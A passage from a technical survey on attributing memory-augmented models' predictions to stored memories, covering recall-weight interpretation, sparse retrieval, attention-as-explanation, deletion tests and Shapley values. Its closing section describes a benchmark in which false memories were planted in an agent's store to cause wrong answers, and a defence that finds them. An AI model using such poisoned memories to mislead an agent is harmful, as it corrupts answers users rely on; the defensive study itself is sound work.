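Some of these matches are plausible, but the standard for a match is loose. The Quant Quake, a burst of sudden losses at computer-driven funds, happened in August 2007, just before the recall began. Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, just before the recall ended. The January 2007 memory comes from a period of market turbulence, yet Philps and colleagues match the later recalls with stimulus and don't identify what the turbulence and the stimulus had in common. The stimulus in 2013 was in Europe, while the simulation held only emerging-market stocks.

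The two charts also differ on the financial crisis. In the 2018 chart from Philps and colleagues, the crisis memory goes out of use in October 2008. In the 2019 chart, a different memory comes into use in September 2008 and stays in use for more than two years. The periods overlap by only two months, although both fit the description "the financial crisis". The runs used different sets of stocks and different distance measures, so both timelines could be correct, but an interpretation that fits both isn't strong evidence for either.

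CLA's inputs make precise dating harder still. In the 2019 test, the system estimated each factor loading from 36 months of returns, so the loadings for September 2008 mostly describe the years before the crisis. The latest loadings for January 2007 and September 2008 share about 16 months of returns, and such overlap makes nearby dates look somewhat alike whatever was happening in the market. The overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the base learner trained on newer data with even more overlap, and by 2010 the overlap with January 2007 had disappeared.

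### The hindsight problem

Financial history has so many notable events that an analyst can find one near almost any date. Suppose a list for 2006 to 2017 has 12 events in 132 months, and an event counts as a match if it falls within three months of a recall. Each event then has a seven-month window, and if no windows overlap, they cover 84 months, or 64 per cent of the period. Three dates picked at random would all match about a quarter of the time.

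Long recalls are even easier to match to events. The January 2007 memory had the highest weight for 28 months in a row, and if the 12 events were evenly spaced, any 28-month stretch would include at least two of them. An analyst who can choose the events after seeing the chart can find matches even more easily.

A fair test would set the standard for comparing months before scoring any recalls. For example, an investigator could label each month turbulent or calm depending on whether market volatility exceeded a set level. The score $s$ would be the share of recall months with the same label as the month when the system wrote the recalled memory. Three checks would help interpret the score.

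**Shuffled write times** show what score to expect by chance. The investigator keeps the recall periods as they are, gives each memory a random write date from before its first recall, and calculates the score again. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : s_b \geq s\}}{B + 1}$$

where $s_b$ is the score from shuffle $b$ and $\#$ counts the shuffles that score at least as well as the real timeline. If 30 out of 999 do, $p$ is 3.1 per cent. Simply swapping the real write dates between memories wouldn't work for a run with three memories, because there are only six arrangements and $p$ could never fall below one in six. The recall periods need to stay whole because breaking them into separate months would make chance matches look rarer than they are.

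**Placebo memories** test whether the write date matters. A placebo is a copy of the base learner from a month when its error was too small to trigger a write. The investigator adds placebos from, say, October 2006 and April 2007 and measures their distances from the 2008 data. If they are about as close as the January 2007 memory, January is not special. Because the returns overlap, placebos should be similar in age to the real memory. Raw distances are better than recall weights here, since adding any memory changes all the weights in CLA.

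Repeated runs from different random starts show whether the system writes a memory near the same date each time and recalls it in the same periods. However, all the runs use the same market history, so 50 runs that agree are evidence about only one financial crisis. Evidence about crises in general would have to come from other markets or decades.

Neither CLA paper reports a test of this kind, and Philps and colleagues describe the January 2007 interpretation as qualitative, so that interpretation is best treated as a hypothesis.

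### When the correct time is known

Some artificial tasks avoid the hindsight problem because the researchers know which step the system should recall, as in the T-maze. Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, tested this in looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. Each pass through the block had to carry out one step of Rule 30, a simple rule that updates a row of 64 binary cells:

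$$x_i' = x_{i-1} \oplus (x_i \lor x_{i+1})$$

A cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The symbol $\lor$ means "or", and $\oplus$ means "one or the other but not both". After $H$ steps, the model had to reproduce the row from an earlier step $q$. That row's age is $H - q$. We therefore know exactly what the correct answer is and when it was written.

With up to 20 steps, the plain looped model recalled 53.8 per cent of rows exactly. Adding a gate that depended on the input raised this to 70.5 per cent, and LSTM-UT, which adds a separate gated memory cell, reached 67.6 per cent. Every model recalled the newest rows almost perfectly and the oldest at close to chance. This pattern suggests a trace that fades as the model keeps computing, because age wouldn't have to matter if the model were looking up stored copies.

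One of the models, CoTFormer, keeps a separate copy of every earlier state. To test whether it used these copies, Kavuncu and Hafez replaced the copy of the requested row with values from another input. In two of three models trained on up to 6 steps, this reduced recall to chance for most queries. In the models trained on up to 12 steps that recalled well, replacing or hiding the copy changed recall by at most 2.2 percentage points. Those models could reproduce a row from a given step without depending on the memory from that step.

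They also swapped LSTM-UT's memory cell between two inputs. When they asked one model for the row from two steps back, it returned the other input's row 99.6 per cent of the time. For some other ages the swap had almost no effect, so the model was carrying those rows elsewhere. The ages that depended on the cell varied between trained models. They had an exact record of write times but still needed an intervention to find out where each answer came from.

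### Temporal validity

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a forecaster's accuracy is not enough to judge its memory, and propose four measures. Retention is whether the system can still recover a known event as time passes. Retrieval quality is whether the right memory is among those it recalls, compared with random recall, no recall and, where possible, perfect recall. Memory management covers decisions to write, update and forget memories. Temporal validity is whether the system rejects or gives less weight to memories from a regime that no longer applies.

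The closest existing benchmark, *TS-Haystack* (2026), mainly tests retention. It hides short events at known positions in long sensor recordings. In one set of results, the best model located the event in 34 per cent of 15-minute recordings but only 6 per cent of nine-hour ones. Random guessing scored 17 per cent and 1 per cent, respectively.

Temporal validity is harder to test because an old memory may be obsolete or only dormant. Nguyen and colleagues contrast a factory that replaces a core component with a factory that goes through a seasonal change. Memories of the old component should lose their weight permanently, while memories of last winter should lose it in summer and regain it when winter returns. They don't give a formula, but a simple test could measure the share of recall weight that goes to obsolete memories. A system that deleted its whole store after every change would get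 a perfect score on that measure, so the test should also measure how quickly dormant memories regain their weight.

CLA would probably do badly if the relation between inputs and returns changed while the inputs stayed similar. Its recall-gate compares only inputs, so a memory with an outdated model would keep its weight. A version that also tracked each memory's recent errors could correct this, but only after the year it takes to score a forecast.

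The measure also requires knowing which regimes have ended. A factory has a record of when it replaced a part, and the designer of an artificial series can set the date of each change. But in a market, an old regime may return, so an investigator would have to choose a rule for calling it obsolete before looking at the recall timeline.

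## How few memories does a prediction really depend on?

A reader can check a trace of three memories far more easily than one of three hundred. Philps and colleagues describe the run behind their 2019 chart as sparse, with "only three principle memories recalled/used". This seems inconsistent with their published formula, which spreads the weight quite evenly over all the stored models.

### Few stored, few weighted or few shown

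A trace can look sparse because the system stored few memories, because it gave weight to only a few, or because the chart leaves most of them out. The 2018 run of CLA stored four memories. The nearest-neighbour language model stores 103 million but gives weight to only 1,024 for each word. CLA's charts highlight one model at each date, however many had weight. We need the weights to know how many memories went into a prediction.

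Counting every memory with a weight above zero isn't enough, because a weight of 0.001 then counts as much as one of 0.9. The effective number of memories takes the size of the weights into account:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_m s_m^2}$$

Here $s_m$ is the share of memory $m$, and the shares add up to 1. Four memories with equal shares have an effective number of 4, and a single memory with all the weight has an effective number of 1. In the rugby example, one of the 1,024 recalled memories had a weight of 0.998, so the effective number was barely above 1.

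The worked example for CLA is very different, with an effective number of 2.88 out of a possible 3. The shares were 0.417, 0.333 and 0.250, and their squares add up to 0.347.

*BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of neural networks that process graphs, measures sparsity with entropy, $H = -\sum_m s_m \log s_m$, which is at most the logarithm of the number of items. With natural logarithms, $e^H$ converts the entropy into a number of memories, 2.94 for the same three shares. The benchmark also gives a good reason to measure size. The complete input determines the output, so it is a perfectly faithful explanation, but it is too long to help anyone.

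Both measures overcount duplicates. If two identical copies of a model each have half the weight, they count as two memories, although deleting one would not change the prediction.

### The ceiling on CLA's shares

CLA's corrected formula computes a model's share by subtracting its fraction of the total distance from 1 and dividing the result by $M-1$, where $M$ counts the base learner as well as the memories. Distances can't be negative, so no share can exceed $1/(M-1)$. Because the shares sum to 1, at least $M-1$ of the $M$ models must have nonzero shares. The effective number is also at least $M-1$, because the sum of the squared shares is at most the largest share.

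With the five models of the 2018 run, no model could get more than 25 per cent of the weight, compared with 20 per cent each if all five were equal. Suppose one model's past data matched the present perfectly, with a distance of 0, and the other four were at a distance of 10. The first would get 25 per cent and the others 18.75 per cent each, for an effective number of 4.92. Storing more models makes the weights more nearly equal. With 21 models, the highest possible share is 5 per cent and an equal share is 4.8 per cent.

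So if CLA ran as printed, it did not rely on a few memories selected from a larger store. The sparsity that Philps and colleagues noticed could come from storing few models, or from a chart that highlights only the model with the most weight. Their code might also have applied a rule missing from the papers, such as dropping distant models before mixing.

Philps and colleagues instead suggest that noisy data might lead to less recall because noise makes past contexts harder to tell apart. Under the printed formula, this would have the opposite effect, because contexts that are hard to tell apart have similar distances, which moves the shares closer to equal.

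### What recalling a single model cost

CLA's predictions would have been much simpler to trace if the system had used only the closest stored model. In 2018, Philps and colleagues ran 50 simulations with that design and another 50 in which the system weighted all the models by similarity.

| Recall rule | Median total return | Median gain over base learner | p-value of median gain | Range of gains |
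|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest model only | 4.23% | 1.47% | 18.18% | −5.98% to 8.36% |
| All models, weighted | 7.18% | 4.24% | 0.02% | −0.72% to 7.33% |

Using one model gave a trace with an effective number of 1, but most of the annual gain disappeared, and the rest was not statistically significant. The worst run was also much worse. Philps and colleagues explain that a past state of the market is unlikely to repeat exactly, so a mixture should generalize better than a single model.

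To check whether averaging alone explained the gain, they also weighted every model equally. Returns were lower than under either of the other rules, although they don't publish the figures. With five models, the similarity weights should usually be close to equal, so it is slightly odd that they did better than the closest model alone while equal weights did worse.

The printed formula could explain this result. Small changes in the weights can change which stocks pass the cut-off for a trade, and the formula is much better at excluding one bad model than at picking out one good one. For example, if four models are at a distance of 1 and the fifth is at 96, the first four get 24.75 per cent each and the fifth gets 1 per cent. But an unprinted rule that favours the closest models more strongly would also explain the result. A log of the actual weights would show which rule was used.

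### Recalling at most k memories

Other designs build the limit into the read operation. Ke, Goyal and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse Attentive Backtracking*, added a store of past hidden states to an LSTM and allowed it to recall at most $k$ of them at each step. The system works as follows:

1. The LSTM combines the new input with its previous state to produce a provisional hidden state.
2. A small network compares this state with every memory and gives each memory a score, $a_i$.
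3. The system subtracts the $(k+1)$th highest score from all the scores and replaces any negative result with zero.
4. It divides the results by their total to get the recall weights.
5. It adds the weighted sum of the selected memories to the provisional hidden state, and also sends that sum directly to the output layer.
6. At regular intervals, it stores the new hidden state as another memory.

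The third and fourth steps give the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\max(0,\; a_i - a_{(k+1)})}{\sum_j \max(0,\; a_j - a_{(k+1)})}$$

where $a_{(k+1)}$ is the highest score that misses the cut.

The limit matters most during training. An LSTM normally learns by passing gradients back through every step of the sequence, which is slow for long sequences. Engineers often stop the gradients after a fixed number of steps, but the network then can't learn from anything earlier. In Ke and colleagues' design, the gradient goes directly to the selected memories, however old they are, and continues back for a few steps before each one. Unselected memories get no gradient through this route.

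They tested this on a task where the network reads ten digits, waits through 100 blank steps and then has to reproduce them. With five memories per step and gradients that ran back only five steps at a time, it got every digit right. A version that recalled all its memories, with the same limit on gradients, got 40.5 per cent right. That version also scored 100 per cent when gradients could pass through the whole sequence, so sparsity seems to have helped by directing a limited training signal to the right places. However, with gradients limited to one step, recalling one memory instead of five reduced accuracy from 100 to 57.9 per cent.

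This kind of training can also affect which memories appear in the trace. Ke and colleagues write that time steps the network treats as uninteresting "are ignored and starve". If the network doesn't select a useful memory early in training, it may never learn to, so a memory's absence from the trace doesn't prove that the memory was irrelevant.

A short list of memories does not cover everything the output depends on, because the LSTM's ordinary state also carries information forward and the trace records only the jumps.

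### Letting the scores decide how many

With a fixed $k$, the designer chooses the limit in advance. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a replacement for softmax in which the number of non-zero weights depends on the scores. Sparsemax finds the set of weights closest to the scores, on the condition that the weights add up to 1 and none is negative. The solution is

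$$w_i = \max(0,\; z_i - \tau)$$

where $z_i$ is the score of memory $i$ and $\tau$ is the threshold that makes the weights add up to 1. To find $\tau$, the system sorts the scores from highest to lowest and finds the largest $n$ for which $1 + n z_{(n)}$ is greater than the sum of the top $n$ scores. It then subtracts 1 from that sum and divides by $n$.

Suppose four memories, A to D, have scores of 4.5, 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5. The test succeeds for the top two, since 1 + 2 × 4.0 = 9 is greater than their sum of 8.5, but fails for the top three, since 1 + 3 × 2.5 = 8.5 is less than their sum of 11. The threshold is therefore (8.5 − 1)/2 = 3.75, and subtracting it from the top two scores gives A a weight of 0.75 and B a weight of 0.25. The table compares this with other rules.

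| Rule | A | B | C | D | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over all four | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 2.23 |
| Softmax over the top two | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 1.89 |
| Ke and colleagues, top two | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 1.96 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 |

Three of the rules recall the same two memories, but a weight of zero doesn't mean the same thing in each. Under sparsemax, removing C would change nothing, because the threshold depends only on the memories above it. Under the rule of Ke and colleagues, the system subtracts C's score from the others. If C's score rose from 2.5 to 3.9, its weight would still be zero, but A's weight would rise from 57 to 86 per cent. A memory can therefore affect the output without appearing in the list of recalled memories, so a complete log should also include the highest score among the memories that weren't recalled.

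Exact zeros also help a system recall one memory without mixing in others. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) studies networks that retrieve a stored pattern from a partial or noisy version. With sparse rules, including a family related to sparsemax, these networks can return a single pattern exactly, unlike the earlier softmax version, which may settle on a blend of several. *STanHop* (2023) builds a time-series forecaster with an external memory on a similar sparse network. The forecaster ranked in the top two in 47 of 58 test settings, so sparse retrieval is compatible with good forecasts.

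### Writing to few slots but reading them all

Sparsity can also apply to writing. Afzal, Bick and colleagues (2026), in *Raven*, describe a language model with a fixed number of memory slots, usually 256 in each part of the network. For each token, a component called a router scores the slots, keeps the top $K$ and scales their scores to get write strengths $r_t[i]$. Slot $i$ then changes as follows:

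$$S_t[i] = e^{a_t r_t[i]}\, S_{t-1}[i] + \left(1 - e^{a_t r_t[i]}\right) u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the new content and $a_t$ is a negative number that sets how fast old content fades. If $a_t$ is −2 and the write strength is 0.5, the slot keeps 37 per cent of its old content and takes 63 per cent from the new token. If the router doesn't select the slot, the write strength is 0 and the slot doesn't change.

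This lets the model keep old information for longer. In one test, models had to retrieve a number hidden in repetitive text. A Raven model with about 400 million parameters succeeded 91.4 per cent of the time at 32,000 tokens, 16 times the length of its training texts, compared with 22.1 per cent for the next-best model in its group. But when the task was to find a longer code in ordinary prose, Raven's success rate was 13.4 per cent at 4,000 tokens and 1 per cent at 8,000.

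For tracing, the useful quantity is what Afzal and colleagues call the effective sequence length of a slot, which is the number of tokens that the router has sent to it:

$$T_{\text{eff}}(i) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[r_t[i] \neq 0\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise. If each token goes to 32 of 256 slots, then after 16,000 tokens the average slot has received 2,000 of them. Even a prediction based on just one slot could depend on a very large number of past tokens.

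The average hides a lot of variation. On a prompt that contained a password, some slots received almost only the password's tokens. A read from such a slot would be fairly easy to trace. But Raven reads with an ordinary softmax over all the slots, so a short recall trace would need a cut-off, as it does for the DNC.

It is also unclear how sparse the writes need to be. Afzal and colleagues conclude that writing to 32 of 256 slots is the best balance, but most of their main results for the 400-million-parameter model match the run that wrote to 128. In a test with numbers hidden in 8,000-token essays, the model succeeded 18.4 per cent of the time with 32 slots, 81.6 per cent with 128, and 47.8 per cent with all 256. With 128, the average slot receives half the text.

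### Is sparse attention easier to interpret?

Martins and Astudillo suggested that sparsemax could make models more interpretable by identifying items that might be relevant to a decision. Treviso and Martins (2020) developed this idea for text classifiers in *The Explanation Game*. They treated the words with non-zero attention as the explanation and gave them to a "layperson", either a human or a simple model, who had to guess the classifier's decision. Classifiers with sparse attention were almost as accurate as those with softmax. On IMDb film reviews, accuracy was 91.5 per cent with sparsemax and 91.8 per cent with softmax. Explanations based on attention did better overall than those based on gradients or erasing words.

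However, this test measures how well an explanation communicates the decision. A layperson who sees the word "dreadful" will probably guess that the classifier called the review negative, whether or not that word influenced the classifier.

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested influence more directly. Their classifiers turned each word into a hidden state and then applied attention to those states. They compared the attention weights with gradient-based estimates of the influence of each hidden state and each original word. The table gives the IMDb results as rank correlations, where 1 means that attention and influence put the items in the same order.

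| Network and item | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, hidden states | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, words | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Transformer, hidden states | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, words | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Sparse attention was very good at identifying the influential hidden states, but no better at identifying the influential words. Its high scores for hidden states are partly automatic, since a state with a weight of exactly zero can't influence the output through attention. The low scores for words make sense because each hidden state mixes information from many words. On a scale where 0 means that one word determines a hidden state and 1 means that all words matter equally, the LSTM scored 0.72 with sparsemax and 0.71 with softmax.

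Meister and colleagues conclude that sparsity may even make attention less useful as an explanation. The evidence for that stronger claim is mixed. On SST, another set of texts labelled by sentiment, the LSTM's correlation for words rose from 0.25 to 0.45 with sparsemax. Meister and colleagues also write that sparser attention spread influence over more words, but the correlations they report have the opposite sign.

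Their main finding applies directly to stores of hidden states, such as the one in Ke and colleagues' system. A trace may accurately list three hidden states without narrowing the prediction down to three past events. This is less of a problem for a store of past examples, because each entry is the past event itself.

Later tests are more favourable to sparsity. *Sparse Token Routing in Efficient Transformers* (2026) removed the tokens that different methods scored as most important and measured how much the output fell. On 200 medical questions, the output fell by 0.328 using a sparse model's own scores and by 0.294 using the ordinary attention of BERT, a dense model. The sparse scores did best, but dense attention also passed the test, so sparsity wasn't necessary for a useful ranking.

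Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, went much further by retraining whole language models to use as few attention links as possible. Their method gives every link between two tokens a gate that is either open or shut, and penalizes the expected number of open gates. The penalty grows while the prediction error stays below a set limit. A model with 7 billion parameters kept only 0.44 per cent of its links, and its prediction error rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

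They then looked for the smallest set of components that could account for 90 per cent of a model's preference for the right answer with everything else frozen. On a letter-copying task, the original GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads (units that each carry out one attention operation), and the sparse version needed 9. Across all the tasks, the sparse models needed between 5 and 97 times fewer links. This is better evidence than a correlation because it comes from intervening in the model.

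This result may differ from Meister and colleagues' because the sparsity was in a different place. Their LSTM could still freely mix information from different words before the sparse step. In a transformer, information moves between tokens only through attention, so making attention sparse in every layer also limits how much the hidden states can mix.

Draye and colleagues also explain why a fixed top-$k$ limit would not have worked. It gives every query the same number of links, but a head in their sparse GPT-2 had, on average, fewer than one open link per query. Their gates can all close at once, so a head can retrieve no memories. Top-$k$ and sparsemax always distribute all the weight, even when no memory is relevant.

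*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation of this approach. The smaller set of components also belongs to the fine-tuned model, and the original may have reached the same answer differently. Draye and colleagues themselves warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

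## Does a high recall weight mean that the memory changed the prediction?

A recall weight measures how much of the recalled mixture came from one memory. Whether the prediction would have been different without that memory also depends on what the other memories hold and how the rest of the network uses the mixture. In 2019, language researchers argued over almost the same question about attention weights, which are in effect recall weights over the words of a single text.

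### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks in which an LSTM processes a text in both directions and attention then mixes the resulting hidden states. They reasoned that if the attention weights explained the predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions.

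To test the first idea, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they removed the word. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation with attention averaged 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for removal. The gradient and removal rankings generally agreed with each other much better than with attention. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspect that the weak agreement comes from hidden states that already mix many words, which fits what Meister and colleagues later found with sparse attention.

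To test the second idea, they froze the trained network and changed only the weights. Shuffling them often made little difference. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative film review, the original weights are concentrated on the word "waste" and the altered ones on "was", but the network outputs 0.01 both times. One exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where positive diagnoses depended on a few telling words and moving the weights away from them did change the output.

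In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the first experiment but criticized the second because Jain and Wallace had set the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. An average IMDb review has 179 words and the output is one number, so it is unsurprising that some other weighting gives the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a set of weights can be an explanation without being the only one.

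They also checked whether the networks needed attention at all. With every weight fixed at the same value, the score for classifying news stories fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Altering the weights in such a network proves little, because the network hardly depends on them. For diabetes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. (These are F1 scores, which combine how many of the positive cases a classifier finds with how often its positive answers are right.)

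Wiegreffe and Pinter then successfully trained a whole network to imitate the original's predictions while using very different weights. To test whether the new weights were as good as the original network's, they gave each set to a simpler model that processes each word separately.

| Weights given to the simpler model | IMDb | Short film reviews | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
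| From the original network | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the imitator | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, and the imitator's were usually much worse, with anaemia as the exception. So ordinary attention learns which words matter for a task. But this doesn't show that the original network relied on those words for a given prediction, and the imitator is evidence that a network can reach the same predictions with other weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether we want a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation.

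*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention as a faithful measure of each word's importance when other methods exist for that purpose. The same objection applies to recall weights, although they are still worth logging as a record of which memories the model accessed.

### Deleting the nearest neighbour

The Paris example shows why shuffling the recall weights is a poor test of influence. Two of its three memories hold the word "Paris", with recall weights of 0.665 and 0.245. Swapping those weights leaves the probability of "Paris" at 0.377, although both memories contributed to it.

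Deleting a memory tests more directly whether it changed the prediction, but the results also need careful interpretation because the softmax rescales the remaining weights. Without Memory 1, the weight of Memory 2 rises from 0.245 to 0.731, and Memory 2 replaces most of the lost votes.

| Memory | Next word | Recall weight | Contribution to "Paris" | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | 0.665 | 0.166 | 0.045 |
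| 2 | Paris | 0.245 | 0.061 | 0.007 |
| 3 | Lyon | 0.090 | 0 | −0.023 |

A positive deletion effect means that the probability falls when the memory goes. Memory 3 contributes nothing to "Paris", but deleting it raises the probability, because its weight passes to the other two. For a memory that holds the predicted word, the deletion effect is

$$\lambda\, a_i\,\frac{1-p_{kNN}}{1-a_i}$$

where $a_i$ is its recall weight, $p_{kNN}$ is the share of the votes for that word and $\lambda$ is the mixing weight. If all the recalled memories agree, $p_{kNN}$ is 1 and every deletion effect is zero, however large the weights. Deleting Memories 1 and 2 together lowers the probability by 0.227, over four times the sum of their separate effects.

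These figures are for the case where nothing replaces the deleted memory. A real system would usually fetch the next nearest memory. With a replacement at distance 4, deleting Memory 1 would lower the probability by 0.039 if the replacement held "Paris" and by 0.061 if it held "Lyon". Anyone reporting a deletion test should therefore state whether the system searched again after the deletion.

### Two interchangeable memories

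Suppose an agent answers a question correctly if it has at least one of two memories, A and B, and incorrectly if it has neither. A correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0. Removing either memory alone doesn't change the score because the other remains, so each has a deletion effect of zero. Removing both lowers the score from 1 to 0.

The Shapley value avoids this problem because it averages over both orders of adding the two memories. If A is added first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If B is added first, the reverse happens. Each memory's average contribution is one half, and the two contributions add up to the full score.

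In the Paris example, the base learner gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20, and the memories raise it by 0.177. The Shapley values for Memories 1, 2 and 3 are 0.118, 0.100 and −0.040, which add up to this increase apart from rounding. Memory 3's value is negative because it took votes away from "Paris".

However, a Shapley value doesn't show what would happen if a memory were deleted. A and B each have a value of one half, yet an engineer could delete either one without changing the answer. Shapley values are suited to dividing credit or blame, but deletion effects are better for deciding whether to remove one memory. Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because ten memories have 1,024 subsets and twenty have over a million.

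### Removing passages at random

ContextCite, the removal test for text that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, avoids removing passages one by one. It gives each sentence an even chance of staying, runs the model on the shortened text, and records the probability of the original response. After a number of such runs, it fits a linear model:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ stayed and 0 if it didn't, and the fitted $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The fit favours solutions in which most scores are zero, because a typical statement depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

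Random removal also helps with interchangeable memories, since both are missing in about a quarter of the runs. An ordinary linear fit to the scores of A and B gives each of them one half, the same as the Shapley value. But for $r$ interchangeable memories, the linear fit gives each one $1/2^{r-1}$, while the Shapley value is $1/r$. With ten copies, the linear fit gives 0.002 and the Shapley value is 0.1, so this kind of test could still miss an influential fact that is stored many times.

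Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with the average attention each sentence received. Attention did almost as well for one language model, Llama-3-8B, and quite badly for another, Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, suspected that averaging was the problem, because some attention heads follow the relevant text and others don't. Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head:

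$$s_i = \sum_{h} \theta_h A_h(i)$$

$A_h(i)$ is head $h$'s attention to passage $i$, and $\theta_h$ is a coefficient fitted so that the scores $s_i$ predict the effects of random removals. Fitting the coefficients took 32 removals for each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one run.

AT2 predicted the effects of removals about as well as a separate linear model fitted to many removals for each response. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did poorly. So attention weights can be good evidence of influence, but deletion tests were needed to find out which ones. A designer could also use deletion tests to calibrate the read heads of a memory store.

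Neither method can represent a case where one memory is enough. In the example of A and B, the linear fit predicts scores of 0.25 with no memory, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, but the real scores are 0, 1 and 1.

### Finding harmful memories with Shapley values

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, apply Shapley values to memories that make an agent's answers worse, such as notes with a wrong date. If two notes give the same wrong date, deleting one leaves the other to mislead the agent. Their theorem covers any two memories $i$ and $j$ that do the same damage $\Delta$:

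$$v(S) = u(S \setminus \{i,j\}) - \Delta\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[S \text{ contains } i \text{ or } j\big]$$

$v(S)$ is the agent's score with the set of memories $S$, and $u$ is the score without the two harmful memories. When both harmful memories are present, each has a deletion effect of zero and a Shapley value of $-\Delta/2$. In a random order, whichever of the two comes first causes the full loss of $\Delta$, and each comes first half the time. With $r$ such memories, each has a Shapley value of $-\Delta/r$.

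The theorem assumes that a harmful memory does the same damage whatever else the agent has read, but it can't do any damage when the answer is already wrong. Suppose the agent is right only if it has one good memory and neither of two bad ones. A bad memory then does damage only if it comes after the good one and before the other bad one. This happens in one of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is −1/6 rather than −1/2. In one published case where either bad memory reduced the score from 1 to 0, the estimates were −0.281 and −0.156.

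MeClear freezes the set of memories that the agent retrieved. It then adds them one at a time, in 16 random orders, and averages the change in score that each memory causes. Memories with an average below −0.05 count as harmful. MeClear tries hiding the worst one, then the worst two, and so on, and keeps the smallest removal that gives the largest confirmed improvement. The hidden memories stay in the store, because a memory that harms one answer may help another.

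Yang and colleagues also give a limit on the sampling error for $K$ memories and $L$ orders:

$$\Pr\big(\text{largest error} \geq \varepsilon\big) \leq 2K e^{-L\varepsilon^2/2}$$

With five memories, 16 orders and an error of 0.05, the right-hand side is 9.8, so the formula guarantees nothing, because a probability can't exceed 1. Yang and colleagues describe it as a worst-case limit. But five memories have only 32 subsets, and scoring them all would remove the sampling error. If the planted memories are in addition to the five retrieved ones, there are still at most 128 subsets.

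#### The planted-memory test

The test used LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with questions about them. Yang and colleagues stored 11,302 memories from ten conversations and selected questions that the agent reliably answered correctly. A language model then proposed 7,986 false or conflicting memories, of which 1,178 passed a check that they really caused wrong answers. The final 745 cases contained 1,115 planted memories:

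- In 375 cases, a single planted memory caused the error.
- In 285 cases, either of two planted memories was enough to cause it.
- In 85 cases, two planted memories were harmless separately but caused an error together.

MeClear ranked 85.9 per cent of the planted memories as the most harmful in their cases, compared with 38.3 per cent for one-at-a-time deletion. The table compares what each method hid and how often the agent then answered correctly in two trials. The ProxySPEX method also models pairs of memories.

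| Method | Hid every planted memory | Hid exactly the planted ones | Task recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeClear | 86.7% | 47.0% | 82.3% |
| ContextCite | 81.2% | 43.5% | 81.5% |
| ProxySPEX | 76.8% | 54.2% | 77.3% |
| One-at-a-time deletion | 64.2% | 34.2% | 56.8% |

MeClear's large advantage over one-at-a-time deletion comes almost entirely from cases with interchangeable memories, where task recovery was 68.4 per cent with MeClear and 6.3 per cent with deletion. With a single harmful memory, the figures were 89.6 and 87.2 per cent. The interchangeable cases made up 38 per cent of the test. Yang and colleagues chose them by checking that either memory alone kept the answer wrong, so one-at-a-time deletion was bound to fail on most of them. MeClear's advantage in a real store would depend on how common interchangeable memories are there.

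ContextCite came within a percentage point of MeClear on task recovery, and the differences between them were not statistically clear on any measure. The results are therefore good evidence for removing several memories at once, but weak evidence that Shapley values are the best way to do it. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Combining the results for the three kinds of case gives 83.8 per cent of planted memories found and 81.7 per cent task recovery, both a little below the headline figures.

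Yang and colleagues report no running times or prices, but we can estimate the number of runs. On average, 16 random orders of five memories cover about 28 of the 32 subsets, and each subset requires the agent to answer and a second model to judge the answer. Deleting one memory at a time requires only six subsets. MeClear found 67.6 per cent of the planted memories with four orders and 85.9 per cent with 16. The method also needs some way to tell whether an answer is right. The test questions had known answers, but an agent's everyday tasks often don't.

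### One read or the whole history

MeClear hides memories during a single read and does not rerun the conversation that produced them. This is a reasonable way to study one answer, but in a sequence a memory can also affect a prediction by influencing later memories.

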